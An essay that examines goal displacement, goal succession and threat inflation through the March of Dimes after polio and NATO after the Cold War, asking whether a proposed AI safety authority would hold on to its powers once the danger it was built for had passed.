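# Organizations that outlive their mission by finding new threats, and whether an AI safety authority would do the same

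## The argument and the terms it depends on

Some organizations founded to fight one danger outlast it by taking up another. The March of Dimes began as an American campaign against polio and turned to birth defects after a vaccine worked, and NATO continued after the collapse of the Soviet Union, its original adversary. Sociologists and political scientists use several terms for such cases, including goal displacement, goal succession, mission creep and threat inflation. The terms overlap in everyday use, but they describe different things, and some imply stronger criticism than others.

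The subject matters for AI policy because several proposals would give a public body exceptional control over advanced AI while an acute danger lasts. Here, "AI safety authority" means any public body, national or international, with power to restrict or direct the development of advanced AI. Its officials would eventually have to judge whether the danger had passed. The question is whether they would ever find that it had, since that would remove the main reason for their own powers.

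### Why anyone proposes such an authority

The case for an authority usually begins with superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody yet knows how to make such a system pursue aims compatible with human interests (to "align" it), and that a misaligned one could cause human extinction. A company or country that sees the risk cannot easily stop alone, because less cautious rivals would carry on. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly below the scale of many near-frontier models of 2025. Smaller training runs, down to a hundredth of that size, would need the coalition's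 approval and be monitored. Inspectors would track the specialized chips needed for such training, and member states would outlaw some research on AI algorithms. The halt would last until the danger has passed, which could take decades.

On this view, waiting is also risky. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) lists developments that could make later restraint difficult or impossible: AI hardware spreads, algorithms improve, or someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model. Since it may be impossible to identify the point of no return in advance, Barnett wants governments to act early, with measures that impose relatively small burdens now and keep the option of restraint open. A government that follows this reasoning will acquire powers before anyone can measure the danger well, and its officials may be no better able to certify later that the danger has gone.

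A national version has reached the US Congress. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in the Congress then sitting. Because the pause would end only when the department finished its rules, the department would in effect decide how long it lasted.

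Other writers propose that governments build advanced AI themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets priorities for a government-led project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks). These include remaining able to turn away from rapid development if the evidence suggests that it cannot be done safely, and planning from the start for the world after AGI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a US-led public-private partnership among allies, which might cut the number of leading projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate power further and calls for oversight by Congress and the courts.

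That concentration worries even people who take the dangers of AI seriously. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose malpractice. Designers could add checks and balances, but these would be easier to abandon because they would rest on policy rather than competitive pressure. In the worst case, a small group could seize permanent control. The note calls centralization "probably net bad" but considers the whole question very uncertain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a future of extremely fast progress, in which the first project to build AGI could choose whether to hand power back to others.

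A body that forbids the building of powerful AI would not own the most powerful systems, so the fear of a coup applies less to it. It would still have a great deal of power over people. Scher and colleagues concede that central control of AI infrastructure, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers could all serve authoritarian ends. But they argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it.

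Researchers have studied how control of AI would begin much more than how it would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that set out criteria for ending the treaty itself. They mainly describe how a state may leave while the goal is still unmet. Finke also warns that some actor might spend resources on keeping limits on AI in place after safe development has become possible. If loosening the limits depended on an absence of AI incidents, such an actor could even instigate some. Finke does not say who the actor might be, but the history of organizations that outlived their purpose suggests it could be the authority itself.

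### Four terms and a flood agency

An invented case helps keep the terms apart. A river floods a valley every few years. The legislature creates a flood agency, pays for it with a levy, and gives it engineers and the power to forbid building near the water. The agency builds a dam, and the floods stop.

*Goal displacement* occurs when people in an organization start to treat its rules, budget, survival or other means as ends in place of its stated purpose. In the valley, the engineers go on inspecting levees that no longer hold back water. They report the number of inspections as their achievement and defend the levy because it pays for them. Nobody has decided to change the agency's purpose. Goal displacement could also have happened before the dam was finished, if inspections had crowded out the building work.

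In *goal succession*, an organization openly adopts a new purpose after it has achieved the old one or the old one has become irrelevant. For example, the director of a flood-control agency tells the legislature that the floods are over and asks to take on drought instead, and the legislature amends the law. The legislators are the agency's *principals*, the people who can fund, redirect or close it, and they know what they are voting for.

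*Mission creep* is the gradual addition of tasks while an organization still has its original purpose. For example, an agency building a dam to stop floods might take over the riverside roads, then boat licences, then fishing, all while the dam is half built. American newspapers began to use the phrase in 1993 about the United Nations operation in Somalia, which started as humanitarian relief and grew into a hunt for a warlord. Mission creep can happen to an agency whose original purpose never ends, but an agency with many side tasks can turn to them if its main task does end.

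*Threat inflation* is about what people are told about a danger, whatever the organization's purpose. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define it as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". Suppose the flood agency's engineers put the chance of dam failure at one in 10,000 a year. The agency would be inflating the threat if its annual report left out that figure and printed a map of the valley under water. Dam failure would be the agency's *successor threat*, the new danger that an organization takes up after the first one fades. A successor threat may be real or exaggerated. If the agency instead published the figure and asked the legislature for a small dam-safety office, that would be goal succession without threat inflation.

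Writers do not agree on these labels. The dictionary entry *goals-displacement* covers any substitution of other goals for the ones an organization was meant to serve, often to the benefit of its employees. It credits the sociologist Robert Michels, who first noted this in the German Social Democratic Party. The Everyday Sociology Blog (2016) calls the March of Dimes the classic example of goal displacement, while Martins Library (2013), also a blog, uses the same charity as an example of goal succession. Tremblay Boire (2014), writing on nonprofits and their funders, uses a stricter definition in which goal displacement means that routines push out the formal goals, and a turn to a more easily attainable goal is "goal diversion". The strict sense is more useful for judging an authority because routines can push out goals unnoticed, and principals can vote on a change only if someone has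 announced or noticed it.

Threat inflation is the hardest of the four to establish, because the definition requires a disinterested analysis for comparison. In the valley, the only people with instruments inside the dam work for the agency. Thrall and Cramer admit that many scholars, including some of their own contributors, find the definition imperfect. They sort the explanations of apparent inflation into four families. Realists in international relations argue that leaders cannot know an adversary's intentions and so plan for the worst, which means the overestimate often becomes plain only in hindsight. Psychological accounts attribute inflation to biases, including motivated bias, which leaves people who look self-serving sincerely convinced that they are not. Constructivists emphasize national identity and shared norms, which shape what a society finds threatening. Domestic-political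 accounts start with the electoral, bureaucratic or material rewards that some officials get from promoting a threat. Self-interest is central only to this last family, though motivated bias can produce the same exaggeration without anyone lying.

### The argument in five premises

The suspicion about an AI safety authority can now take a more exact form.

1. Organizations try to survive the end of their purpose.
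2. Protective organizations, whose job is to guard people against a danger, do so by taking up new dangers.
3. Their hold on information about those dangers lets them overstate the dangers.
4. Principals accept the new case, and keep up the funding and the powers.
5. An AI safety authority would share these traits.

Therefore an AI safety authority would predictably find new risks and keep its control.

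Premises 1 to 4 generalize about existing organizations, and premise 5 extends the generalization to one that does not exist. The word "predictably" requires these premises to be highly reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first four holds in four cases out of five, given that the earlier ones hold. All four then hold together in about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), before any doubt about premise 5. Someone defending the full conclusion therefore has to show that each premise holds nearly always. Otherwise, they could defend a weaker conclusion, for example that the risk is high enough to plan for.

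The conclusion could also come true with honest officials, because AI keeps changing and officials who watched it closely would probably find new risks. The argument counts against an authority only if its officials would report new risks whether or not the evidence supported them. The argument needs premise 3 to establish this, but as written the premise is only that control of information gives an agency the opportunity to overstate risks. Whether agencies use that opportunity is a separate factual question.

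The natural way to test premise 1 is to count how many public bodies close, and when. Well-known survivors are a biased sample, because few people remember a commission that finished its work and disbanded. Single cases are more useful for testing premise 2. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock 2008) describes how the March of Dimes, a polio foundation, had to choose in 1955 between closing and pursuing a new agenda. NATO is another case, but its members may have kept it because its staff and procedures were useful for new tasks.

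Premise 3 draws on studies of people who had something to gain from alarm. A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that American leaders repeatedly exaggerate national security threats to win support for their policies, and that the country's power encourages this by making ambitious foreign policies possible. Because the chapter is about national leaders, it is less relevant to the premise than evidence about agencies defending a budget or a legal power.

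Premise 4 is about the audience. Thrall and Cramer note that many attempts to inflate a threat have failed, and that scholars disagree about why the Bush administration's claims about Iraq succeeded. The president may have managed the news well, had better information than Congress, or faced a Congress that was unwilling or unable to challenge him so soon after September 11, 2001. Legislators' votes on budgets and renewals also test this premise, as do donors' decisions to keep giving or stop.

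The evidence for premise 5 is in the written designs for an authority and in the conduct of the AI bodies that governments already run. Scher and colleagues suggest that restrictions might be lifted once alignment research has a record of success over several years, experts agree that the methods work, controls on misuse are strong, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously. They add that world leaders may also want progress on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability first. Under a charter with all of those conditions, officials could keep the restrictions long after researchers had solved alignment, without taking up anything new. Observers would first have to read the charter to tell whether officials had found successor threats or were still doing their original job.

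## Goal displacement and goal succession: the March of Dimes after polio

Premise 1, that organizations try to survive the end of their purpose, depends on there being people who want the organization to continue and have enough say in it to get their way. Sociologists began to explain how this happens before the First World War, by studying a political party that was far from achieving its purpose.

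### How means become ends

The German Social Democratic Party was the first socialist party with a million members. Robert Michels was active in it from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), and in *Political Parties* (1911) he tried to explain why a small group of officials ran an organization that preached equality. In the extracts reprinted as *Oligarchy*, Michels starts from practical needs rather than ambition. Ten thousand members cannot meet in one hall to settle every dispute, so they choose delegates, whom they at first control closely. Early leagues of Italian farm workers required a leader to win four-fifths of the vote, and the leader could not negotiate with employers without a written authority signed by every member. As an organization grows, its work becomes harder and calls for people who know the law, write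 well and can speak in public. Eventually it needs people who do nothing else, so the members pay them a salary. The members can no longer follow the details and make do with summary reports. Delegates come to regard the office as theirs by right, and someone elected for one task may stay for life.

The salary changes what an official has to lose. In the early days of German socialism, a local party representative kept his ordinary job, and any pay from the party was small and temporary. By Michels's time, professionals had mostly replaced these part-timers, and from 1906 the party ran a school in Berlin to train more professionals. Of 141 students whose careers Michels reports, 52 were already experienced employees of the labor movement and 49 found jobs in it as soon as they finished. The other 40 had to go back to manual work, and Michels remarks that such students were apt to resent the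 party. An official who lost his post also faced a return to manual work. Jacobin accepts this part of the theory: workers who became full-time politicians usually stopped being working class, and the party gave them social mobility and relative affluence.

Michels called the outcome the "iron law of oligarchy". The sociologist Peter Blau summarizes its effect on the party's goals in *Organizations*, an encyclopedia entry by Blau, Perrow and colleagues. Leaders need a strong organization to carry out a radical program, so they put more and more effort into building it up and protecting it from conservative opponents. Eventually they moderate the program, because a radical one invites attack. A Social Democratic official could sincerely believe that socialism depended on the party's survival, while knowing that his own income did too. Other people would have found it hard to tell whether he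 was acting for socialism or for his income, and he might not have known himself.

The American sociologist Robert Merton described a different route in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the essay that made "displacement of goals" a standard term. A bureaucracy trains its staff to follow rules strictly, so that they treat everyone alike and their colleagues can rely on them. The training works too well, and officials come to value the rule for itself, even where following it defeats its purpose. This can happen without anyone protecting a career. One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials held that Balchen had not met the residence requirement for citizenship because he had been out of the country, on Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica.

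Officials of Merton's kind would be bad at finding a new danger. If the old one disappeared, they would carry on with the old procedures, like the levee inspectors in the invented valley. Taking up a new danger requires leaders who can see that the old purpose is running out and are flexible enough to replace it. Michels's professionals are better candidates, since they moderated their party's program when the party's safety seemed to require it.

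In *Incentive Systems* (1961), Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson proposed that every organization survives by giving people one or more of three kinds of incentive to contribute. *Material* incentives are wages and other rewards with a money value. *Solidary* incentives come from taking part, and include company, status and the pleasure of belonging. *Purposive* incentives come from the stated aim, as when someone gives up evenings to help end a disease. Most organizations offer a mixture, which suggests that when the aim disappears, the people who came for it will lose their reason to stay, while the staff will still want their salaries and the regulars will still enjoy the meetings. In this theory, executives try to keep the organization going, so they then have to offer a new aim or rely on material and solidary incentives.

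None of this makes oligarchy or displacement inevitable. Blau cites a study of the International Typographical Union, a printers' union in which two internal parties competed for office. Strong local branches and members' clubs trained rival leaders and gave them a base, which kept officials from entrenching themselves. In *Avoiding bureaucratization and mission drift in associations*, Rothschild, Chen and colleagues review research on nonprofits and conclude that many avoid both bureaucracy and oligarchy, especially local associations that give every member a say. The sociologist Reinhard Bendix objected more generally in 1947 that a ruling clique cannot hold back an organization's success while everybody else agrees on what success is and how to reach it. The clique can impose its own idea of success only as long as the members disagree widely about both. It is much easier for members to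 argue for decades about whether Germany has become socialist than about whether a vaccine prevents polio.

### When the purpose ends

Bendix's argument appears in *Voluntary Associations*, an encyclopedia article that the sociologist David Sills wrote in the late 1960s. Sills thought the literature on organizations was too gloomy, because writers in the tradition of Michels treated any change of goals as decay even though the new goals might be better than the old ones. He took the idea of goal succession from a 1955 study in which Blau observed two government agencies. When officials there achieved a goal, or events made it irrelevant, they often moved on to new goals instead of clinging to their routines. Blau wrote that success "generates a strain toward finding new objectives", because an organization has to motivate its members and justify its existence. Michels worried about the same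 pressure, but he and Blau disagree about whether the result is usually bad.

Sills also pointed out that organizations rarely clearly achieve their goals, so sociologists had few chances to study what success does to them. More often the world changes and the goal becomes irrelevant or impossible. The best-known example is the Townsend movement, which History News Network's *Creating the "Senior Citizen" Political Identity* describes as by far the largest American social movement of the 1930s. Its founder, the physician Francis Townsend, wanted the federal government to end the Depression by paying old people every month. The movement was arguably the main force behind Social Security's old-age pensions. Then the Depression ended, private pensions spread, and the plan lost its urgency.

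Messinger began his 1955 study of the movement's decline by observing that the organized part of a social movement may remain intact long after the movement has lost its impetus. The Townsend organization did remain, but its clubs came to provide recreation for the elderly, and it supported itself partly by retail sales. The sociologist Charles Perrow, Blau's fellow contributor to *Organizations*, writes that the leaders apparently accepted the change because insisting on the original politics would have further weakened a dying organization. In Clark and Wilson's terms, companionship and merchandise had replaced the purpose. Perrow treats this as goal succession, but under the stricter definitions used here it is closer to goal displacement, because fellowship had been a means of holding members together for a political campaign and became the main reason for meeting. The change did not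 save the movement, which stopped recruiting effectively and lost most of its strength. Premise 2 implies that protective organizations will find a new danger, but the Townsend leaders did not, and people can also keep an organization alive by making it pleasant to belong to.

Other leaders accepted decline rather than change. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union campaigned for abstinence from alcohol and saw the United States adopt national prohibition and then repeal it. After repeal, it could have returned to the broader welfare goals it once had. Perrow says the members chose not to, and that the organization seemed to be dying because they valued ideological purity more than survival. Sills, working from the same research, lists no change in the union's size but agrees that it was in retreat. The Sons of Liberty and the Committees of Correspondence, which had organized American resistance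 to Britain, went further and dissolved once the Revolution had achieved their aims.

Sills counted two adaptations as successes. The Young Men's Christian Association moved from evangelism toward sport and social activities, and admitted women, boys and non-Protestants. After the world wars, the American Red Cross had a structure and budget too large for disaster relief alone. It added public health work and a blood donor program, and it continued to grow. But Sills warned that his evidence was too fragmentary to show when an association would adapt.

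Zald and Ash (1966) tried to work out those conditions. They denied that movement organizations inevitably grow conservative or preoccupied with survival. They argued that an organization's fate depends on whether public sentiment is rising or falling, its relations with other organizations in the same field, whether it has succeeded or failed, and how it recruits members and keeps them committed. They expected organizations with specific goals to be more likely to vanish after success than those with broad goals, and organizations that relied on solidary incentives to have a better chance of lasting. The Townsend leaders faced falling public interest but still had members who liked to meet, so the organization survived without its original purpose. The American polio charity is harder to predict. Its very specific goal pointed toward closure, but it also had thousands of local branches whose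 volunteers were attached to the organization itself.

### A charity that planned for its own success

President Franklin Roosevelt, who was disabled by polio, created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in January 1938. "Infantile paralysis" was a common name for polio, and the March of Dimes was at first only the name of the foundation's annual appeal. Roosevelt chose Basil O'Connor, his friend and former law partner, to run the foundation. O'Connor later said he had never been a "public do-gooder" but had started enjoying it. Under his autocratic management, the foundation grew to 3,100 county chapters. They raised tens of millions of dollars, mostly in small gifts, and the foundation spent the money on research, professional training, public education and patient care.

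In 1951, when Jonas Salk began developing a vaccine with the foundation's money, O'Connor told Melvin Glasser, a colleague from the American Red Cross, that he was like the head of General Motors and "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete". Baghdady and Maddock, who reconstructed the story from the foundation's archives, report that O'Connor then invited Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future. Glasser joined the staff in 1953 and worked on that question with O'Connor and Raymond Barrows, the executive director, who had also come from the Red Cross.

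The timing supports premise 1. The leaders were looking for a way to continue four years before anyone could announce that the vaccine worked, while polio was still paralyzing children every summer. So does O'Connor's comparison, since a car maker whose model becomes obsolete designs another one. Yet the leaders did nothing to delay their own obsolescence, though they would have had reason to if they had put survival above their purpose. They paid for Salk's research, and in 1954 Glasser's planning slowed for 18 months because he was helping to direct the national trial of the vaccine.

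Glasser began by asking the public. In early 1954 Gallup surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people about what they knew of the foundation, which other health problems they thought important, and how much they might give to programs other than polio. Gallup also asked chapter leaders and volunteers why they worked for the foundation and what weaknesses they saw in it. Researchers at Columbia University interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public about their loyalty to the foundation and their reasons for supporting it. Glasser told O'Connor that hundreds of American organizations had changed their function, but none had first studied what the public would support and then analyzed which needs were unmet.

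The foundation was the strongest voluntary health organization in the country, and the researchers thought it could probably expand into other fields if it kept its middle-class volunteers and its local chapters under national leadership. O'Connor concluded that closing such an organization would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

Sills's book about the foundation, *The Volunteers*, comes from the same period. Anderson notes in a 1958 review that Columbia's Bureau of Applied Social Research and Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion supported the study. Glasser had enlisted the same two bodies for his surveys. Sills was more interested in the local members than in the headquarters, and he examined how they had joined, what they got out of it and how they saw the organization. In 1957 he predicted that the foundation would adjust successfully to losing its goal, because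 the volunteers had already made it more than a single-purpose association. In Clark and Wilson's terms, many of them had reasons to stay that were unrelated to polio.

### Choosing the next disease

Glasser used the surveys to draw up 28 criteria for judging proposals. The essential criteria included requirements that the new program be broader than the polio program and deal with "a potential threat to all people in all regions of the country" and at every level of society. He gave a financial reason, which was that such a problem would suit "the strategy of the small gift and the broad base".

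He then collected statistics on diseases and disabilities, especially problems that other national agencies were neglecting. He found 16 areas in urgent need of work, including birth defects, alcoholism and juvenile delinquency. Scientists, health officials and members of the public sent in suggestions, and some health agencies invited the foundation to take over their operations.

On April 12, 1955, O'Connor announced that the Salk vaccine was a success. When reporters asked what the foundation would do next, he called mental health the greatest single problem facing Americans and said the foundation was considering it. Mary Lasker, a campaigner for medical research, told this story in an oral history interview (Columbia University Libraries, 2006). She had urged O'Connor to take up mental health and thought it a great shame that he did not. When asked what had changed his mind, she said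 she did not know.

According to the foundation's archives, by late 1955 Glasser had narrowed the options for a new mission to geriatrics, mental health, arthritis and birth defects. He wrote detailed proposals, which independent experts and the foundation's leaders reviewed. In November 1956 he met O'Connor, Barrows and Thomas Rivers, the medical director, in the Bahamas to decide.

Glasser considered geriatrics a huge public health concern. But it did not follow naturally from the polio program or suit volunteers who thought of themselves as a citizen army fighting a disease. Rivers feared that the public would come to associate the foundation only with old age. O'Connor thought that people would see geriatrics as welfare, that the chapters would find it dull, and that it offered no clear path for research.

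Mental illness was also widespread, but the leaders saw few ways to apply the research they already sponsored to it. They expected taboo, fear and shame to hamper fundraising. So little was known about promoting mental health that they could not see what useful work to give the volunteers. They also wondered whether staff would be satisfied working with patients who might take years to recover or never recover.

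The group chose arthritis and birth defects, which fitted much better. Both affected children, were major causes of disability, and required rehabilitation similar to that for polio. Rivers reported that a virus might cause arthritis, in which case the foundation could use its existing virus research.

The fundraising operation clearly influenced the choice, but it is hard to say how much of this was self-serving. A charity that knows virology and rehabilitation may well do more good in a field that needs them than in a larger field where it has nothing to offer. Several objections to taking on mental illness followed this reasoning. The fear that a cause would bore the chapters or give the foundation the wrong image had more to do with keeping donors and volunteers. Even that concern is defensible, since research needs funding. The planners never had to choose between the patients and the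 institution because the same arguments served both.

There is also no sign in this history that the planners exaggerated birth defects. Families often kept affected children at home or in institutions, and most people knew little about the subject. If anything, the public was less concerned than the facts justified, so campaigns that raised concern were not threat inflation. But the planners' method could still mislead people about which dangers were greatest. The foundation publicized a real problem that suited its fundraising methods and left other real problems to somebody else, including at least one that its president had called greater. Officials at a public agency who knew of several real dangers could make the same kind of selection without lying.

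### The public moves on

The leaders were optimistic as they prepared to announce the new program. Eleanor Roosevelt, the president's widow, attended the foundation's twentieth anniversary. In her newspaper column, *My Day*, she wrote on January 8, 1958, that she was delighted that the foundation treated its achievements "not as an ending, but as a beginning". In July O'Connor held a press conference at the Waldorf-Astoria Hotel in New York. Radio, television and newsreels carried it across the country. The organization would now be called simply the National Foundation, and it would continue with polio and add arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the central nervous system. O'Connor described it as a force "flexible enough to meet new health problems as they arise".

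This was a very open case of goal succession. O'Connor announced the new purposes to the whole country, and anyone who disliked them could stop giving. He had also given himself an almost unlimited mandate, since a flexible force in the field of health could take on any disease.

The public did not respond when the foundation advertised polio, arthritis and birth defects together as "three faces of crippling". People thought of arthritis as an inevitable part of old age and knew almost nothing about birth defects, so the foundation was, in O'Connor's words, "aiming at a hidden target".

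Contributions had been falling since the vaccine, well before the relaunch. They had reached more than $64 million in 1954. When the foundation changed its mission in 1958, its revenues were $35 million, and the decline lasted about a decade in all. O'Connor observed that income had fallen in parallel with the number of polio cases. Most of the donors who left therefore probably did so because they had given to beat polio and believed it was beaten, not because they objected to birth defects as a cause. Purposive incentives would be expected to fail this way. The 1954 surveys had made the leaders overconfident, perhaps because people asked about other diseases while they still feared polio could not easily predict what they would do once the fear had gone.

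The shortage soon became a crisis. The chapters had promised to pay hospitals for the care of polio patients, and by 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed about $7 million. O'Connor had pledged to continue the aid, but he ended it in 1960, which distressed many volunteers who still thought of themselves as belonging to "the Polio Foundation". Headquarters merged chapters to save money, some chapters resisted, and more volunteers left than the leaders had expected. People who still needed help because of polio lost some of it while the foundation was building up its new programs. O'Connor cleared the old debts over several years by moving money from chapters with a surplus to those in deficit.

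O'Connor also protected research. From 1960 every chapter had to send a quarter of its net campaign income to a central research fund, and the foundation committed to helping build and run the Salk Institute for Biological Studies in California. The foundation lacked expertise in its new fields, so O'Connor hired William Clark, a rheumatologist, and Virginia Apgar, an anesthesiologist who had devised the standard score for assessing newborns' health. Clark proposed a national network of treatment centers where specialists from several fields would work as a team. By late 1964 the foundation supported 27 centers for arthritis and 51 for birth defects. Chapters that had once paid for polio patients' care could again show useful work in their own towns. Apgar traveled the country speaking about birth defects and helped dispel the superstition and parental guilt surrounding them.

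Arthritis brought a different problem, because another charity already worked on it. The Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation had twice approached O'Connor about a merger before the relaunch, but its chapters voted to stay separate. It then asked him to keep out of the field for a year while the two sides talked. O'Connor answered that "individual diseases are not the personal property of individual organizations". The two charities then competed, which confused donors and duplicated work. In 1963 the American Rheumatism Association, the rival's parent body, opened talks about a single national charity. The following year all three organizations agreed to rebuild the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation as the Arthritis Foundation, with Clark as its president, and O'Connor gave up his own arthritis program.

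By then polio was under control, which left birth defects as the foundation's only cause. The foundation stepped up its campaign on birth defects and began training volunteers in the subject, and in 1965 contributions rose for the first time in ten years. In 1976 it became the March of Dimes Birth Defects Foundation.

In the late 1960s, Sills judged that his prediction had been correct, since the foundation was still a successful health association in 1967. But contributions did not return to their 1954 level until the 1980s, and by then consumer prices had at least tripled. Annual revenues had passed $244 million by 2008, but the 1954 contributions would have been worth roughly $500 million in 2008 dollars. The volunteers' attachment to the organization, on which Sills had based his forecast, kept it going through the years of lower contributions but did not prevent the decline.

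The March of Dimes case therefore supports premises 1 and 2 well, at least for one organization, but supports premise 4 much less. The foundation's principals were in effect its donors, and they did not simply accept its case for a new mission. No single donor could close the foundation, but any donor could stop giving, and enough did to defeat the plan for a flexible force against all disease. The foundation recovered only after its leaders settled on a single purpose that people could understand. Taxpayers cannot withdraw their support in the same way, so if the officials of a tax-funded agency proposed a similarly open-ended mandate, legislators would have to refuse it on their behalf.

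### Whether the foundation should have closed

O'Connor argued that closing the foundation would waste its experience, talent, popularity, ties to local communities and scientific know-how, which nobody could quickly rebuild if a new need arose. Defenders of NATO could make a similar argument about its staff and procedures.

The management writer Peter Drucker was suspicious of this kind of reasoning. In a passage quoted in the Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal*, he argues that public-service institutions tend to regard their mission as a moral absolute and so do not weigh its costs against its benefits. They redouble their efforts when they fail, and work even harder at what they are already doing as they get closer to success. Joe Maciariello, who wrote the *Journal* entry, concludes that managers should disband an institution when its mission is fulfilled and resist the temptation to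 do good in fields where others are stronger. He names the March of Dimes as a leading example, writing that it had become much less visible and received only a tiny share of charitable donations, while institutions such as Children's Hospital of Los Angeles pursued similar missions more effectively. He asks whether the charity's high administrative costs made it a waste of society's resources.

Drucker's description does not fit the foundation very well. As polio retreated, its leaders planned a change of direction with unusual care and asked outside experts to review it, rather than redoubling their efforts against the disease. Maciariello's complaint is more serious, but he offers no figures on costs or results, and a small share of donations is weak evidence of how well a charity spends them.

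The fate of the foundation's assets is better evidence, and it is mixed. Much of the popularity belonged to the fight against polio and faded with it. Community ties weakened as chapters merged and volunteers left, and by 2008 the 3,100 chapters had been reduced to 52, although the organization still counted more than 3 million volunteers. The foundation's scientific knowledge did not cover the new fields, so O'Connor had to hire people who had it. The habit of funding basic research and the methods of raising money carried over best. O'Connor's argument overstated how much of the organization could be put to a new use, but it had some merit, because the foundation built dozens of treatment centers and later promoted a network of intensive care units for newborn babies. We can't show that closing would have been better, because we don't know whether the donors would have given the same money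 to other medical causes or kept it.

Besides continuing or closing, a charity can pass its staff, money or programs to another organization, which preserves the capacity without preserving the institution. O'Connor did this in 1964 when he gave up the arthritis program. The man who had run much of it went on to lead the Arthritis Foundation. Baghdady and Maddock say O'Connor was willing to give it up because he was deeply committed to curing arthritis and thought that a proper agency for it could be created. But the foundation he led still had another program.

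## Institutions that can be put to new uses: NATO after the Cold War

O'Connor argued that nobody could quickly rebuild an organization like his if a new need arose. NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is a larger test of that argument. Twelve countries founded it in 1949 to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe. By the end of 1991, the Soviet Union had broken up and the Warsaw Pact, the rival alliance it led, had dissolved. NATO kept its headquarters and joint command, went into combat for the first time, and grew to 32 members.

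If NATO's officials found new tasks in order to keep their jobs, the case supports premises 1 and 2. But the member countries may have had their own uses for the alliance, in which case its survival would show little about how officials behave.

### What realists expected

Realists argue that because states have no government above them to protect them, they form alliances against a common enemy and have little reason to stay together once it has gone. Some past alliances fit this view. According to The National Interest's *Is There Life After Victory?*, the coalition against Imperial Germany was defunct by 1920, and the Soviet-American partnership of the Second World War ended only a few months after victory.

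Several realists applied the theory to NATO as the Cold War ended. In *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War*, Mearsheimer (1990) wrote that NATO and the Warsaw Pact would dissolve "if the Cold War is really over". His scenario assumed that Soviet and American forces had both left Europe, but the American forces never did. *A Brief Look at the Recent History of NATO's Future* (Hellmann, 2006) collects other forecasts. In June 1990, Stephen Walt expected NATO's elaborate structure to slow its decline, but thought only a renewed Soviet threat was likely to preserve it in anything like its existing form. That autumn, Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist theorist of the period, called NATO "a disappearing thing", though he said its name might linger on.

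These forecasts were vaguer than they sound. Hellmann points out that neither Walt nor Waltz specified what would count as a change of "form" or as a "significant" institution. In 1997 Walt granted that an alliance could outlast its original conditions if one member was much stronger than the rest, or if the members had shared values, strong institutions or a common identity. He still expected NATO to end eventually, but a forecast without a date is hard to refute. It is also hard to refute the warning in The National Interest's *The Ties That Fray* that NATO might keep its formal structure, and even keep adding members, while the forces that had united Europe and America eroded.

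In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz argued that his forecast had in a basic sense come true. NATO had guaranteed its members against the Soviet Union, and nobody could now say whom it guaranteed them against. In July 1990 it promised new force plans, but that same month its major European members announced large cuts without waiting for them. He thought the organization survived because the United States wanted to keep its hold on European foreign and military policy. Realists had gone wrong, he wrote, by underestimating "America's folly". Cladi's *Realist Explanations of NATO's Endurance in the Post-Cold War Era* describes how other realists also moved from explanations based on threats to ones based on American power. The change makes NATO's survival easier to explain, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction, because a forecaster would need to know what the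 strongest state was going to want.

### Whether the staff could have kept it alive

Waltz cites a count of 2,640 officials at NATO's headquarters in 1993, most of whom presumably wanted to keep their jobs and so had a reason to save the alliance. If people create an organization, he writes, "it will find something to do". He compares NATO with the March of Dimes and judges the charity more favorably, because helping children with birth defects at least resembled its original purpose. But he does not think the officials explain much of NATO's survival, because they could help to sustain it but states determined its fate.

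McCalla (1996), in *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different theory. He accepts that organizations have strong survival instincts, but argues that NATO lasts only as long as its members want it to. He thinks they continued to want it because NATO was part of a broad relationship among them that covered many issues and worked at several levels of government. On this view, a government that left NATO would have put more than its military plans at risk.

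Members did consider alternatives. According to an April 2022 article in NATO's magazine, French president François Mitterrand and West German foreign minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher each proposed absorbing the alliance into a pan-European security structure. Genscher's chancellor, Helmut Kohl, preferred to keep NATO, as did the British, the Canadians, the Turks and most of the other European allies. The administration of President George H. W. Bush firmly agreed, and in 1991 it warned European governments against forming independent positions on defense.

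Waltz reads that warning as evidence of American domination, but he also quotes a senior European diplomat who had a reason to welcome it: "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." NATO spared its European members a contest over which of them would lead. This had been useful to them during the Cold War and did not depend on the Soviet Union's existence.

### Assets for one threat and assets for many

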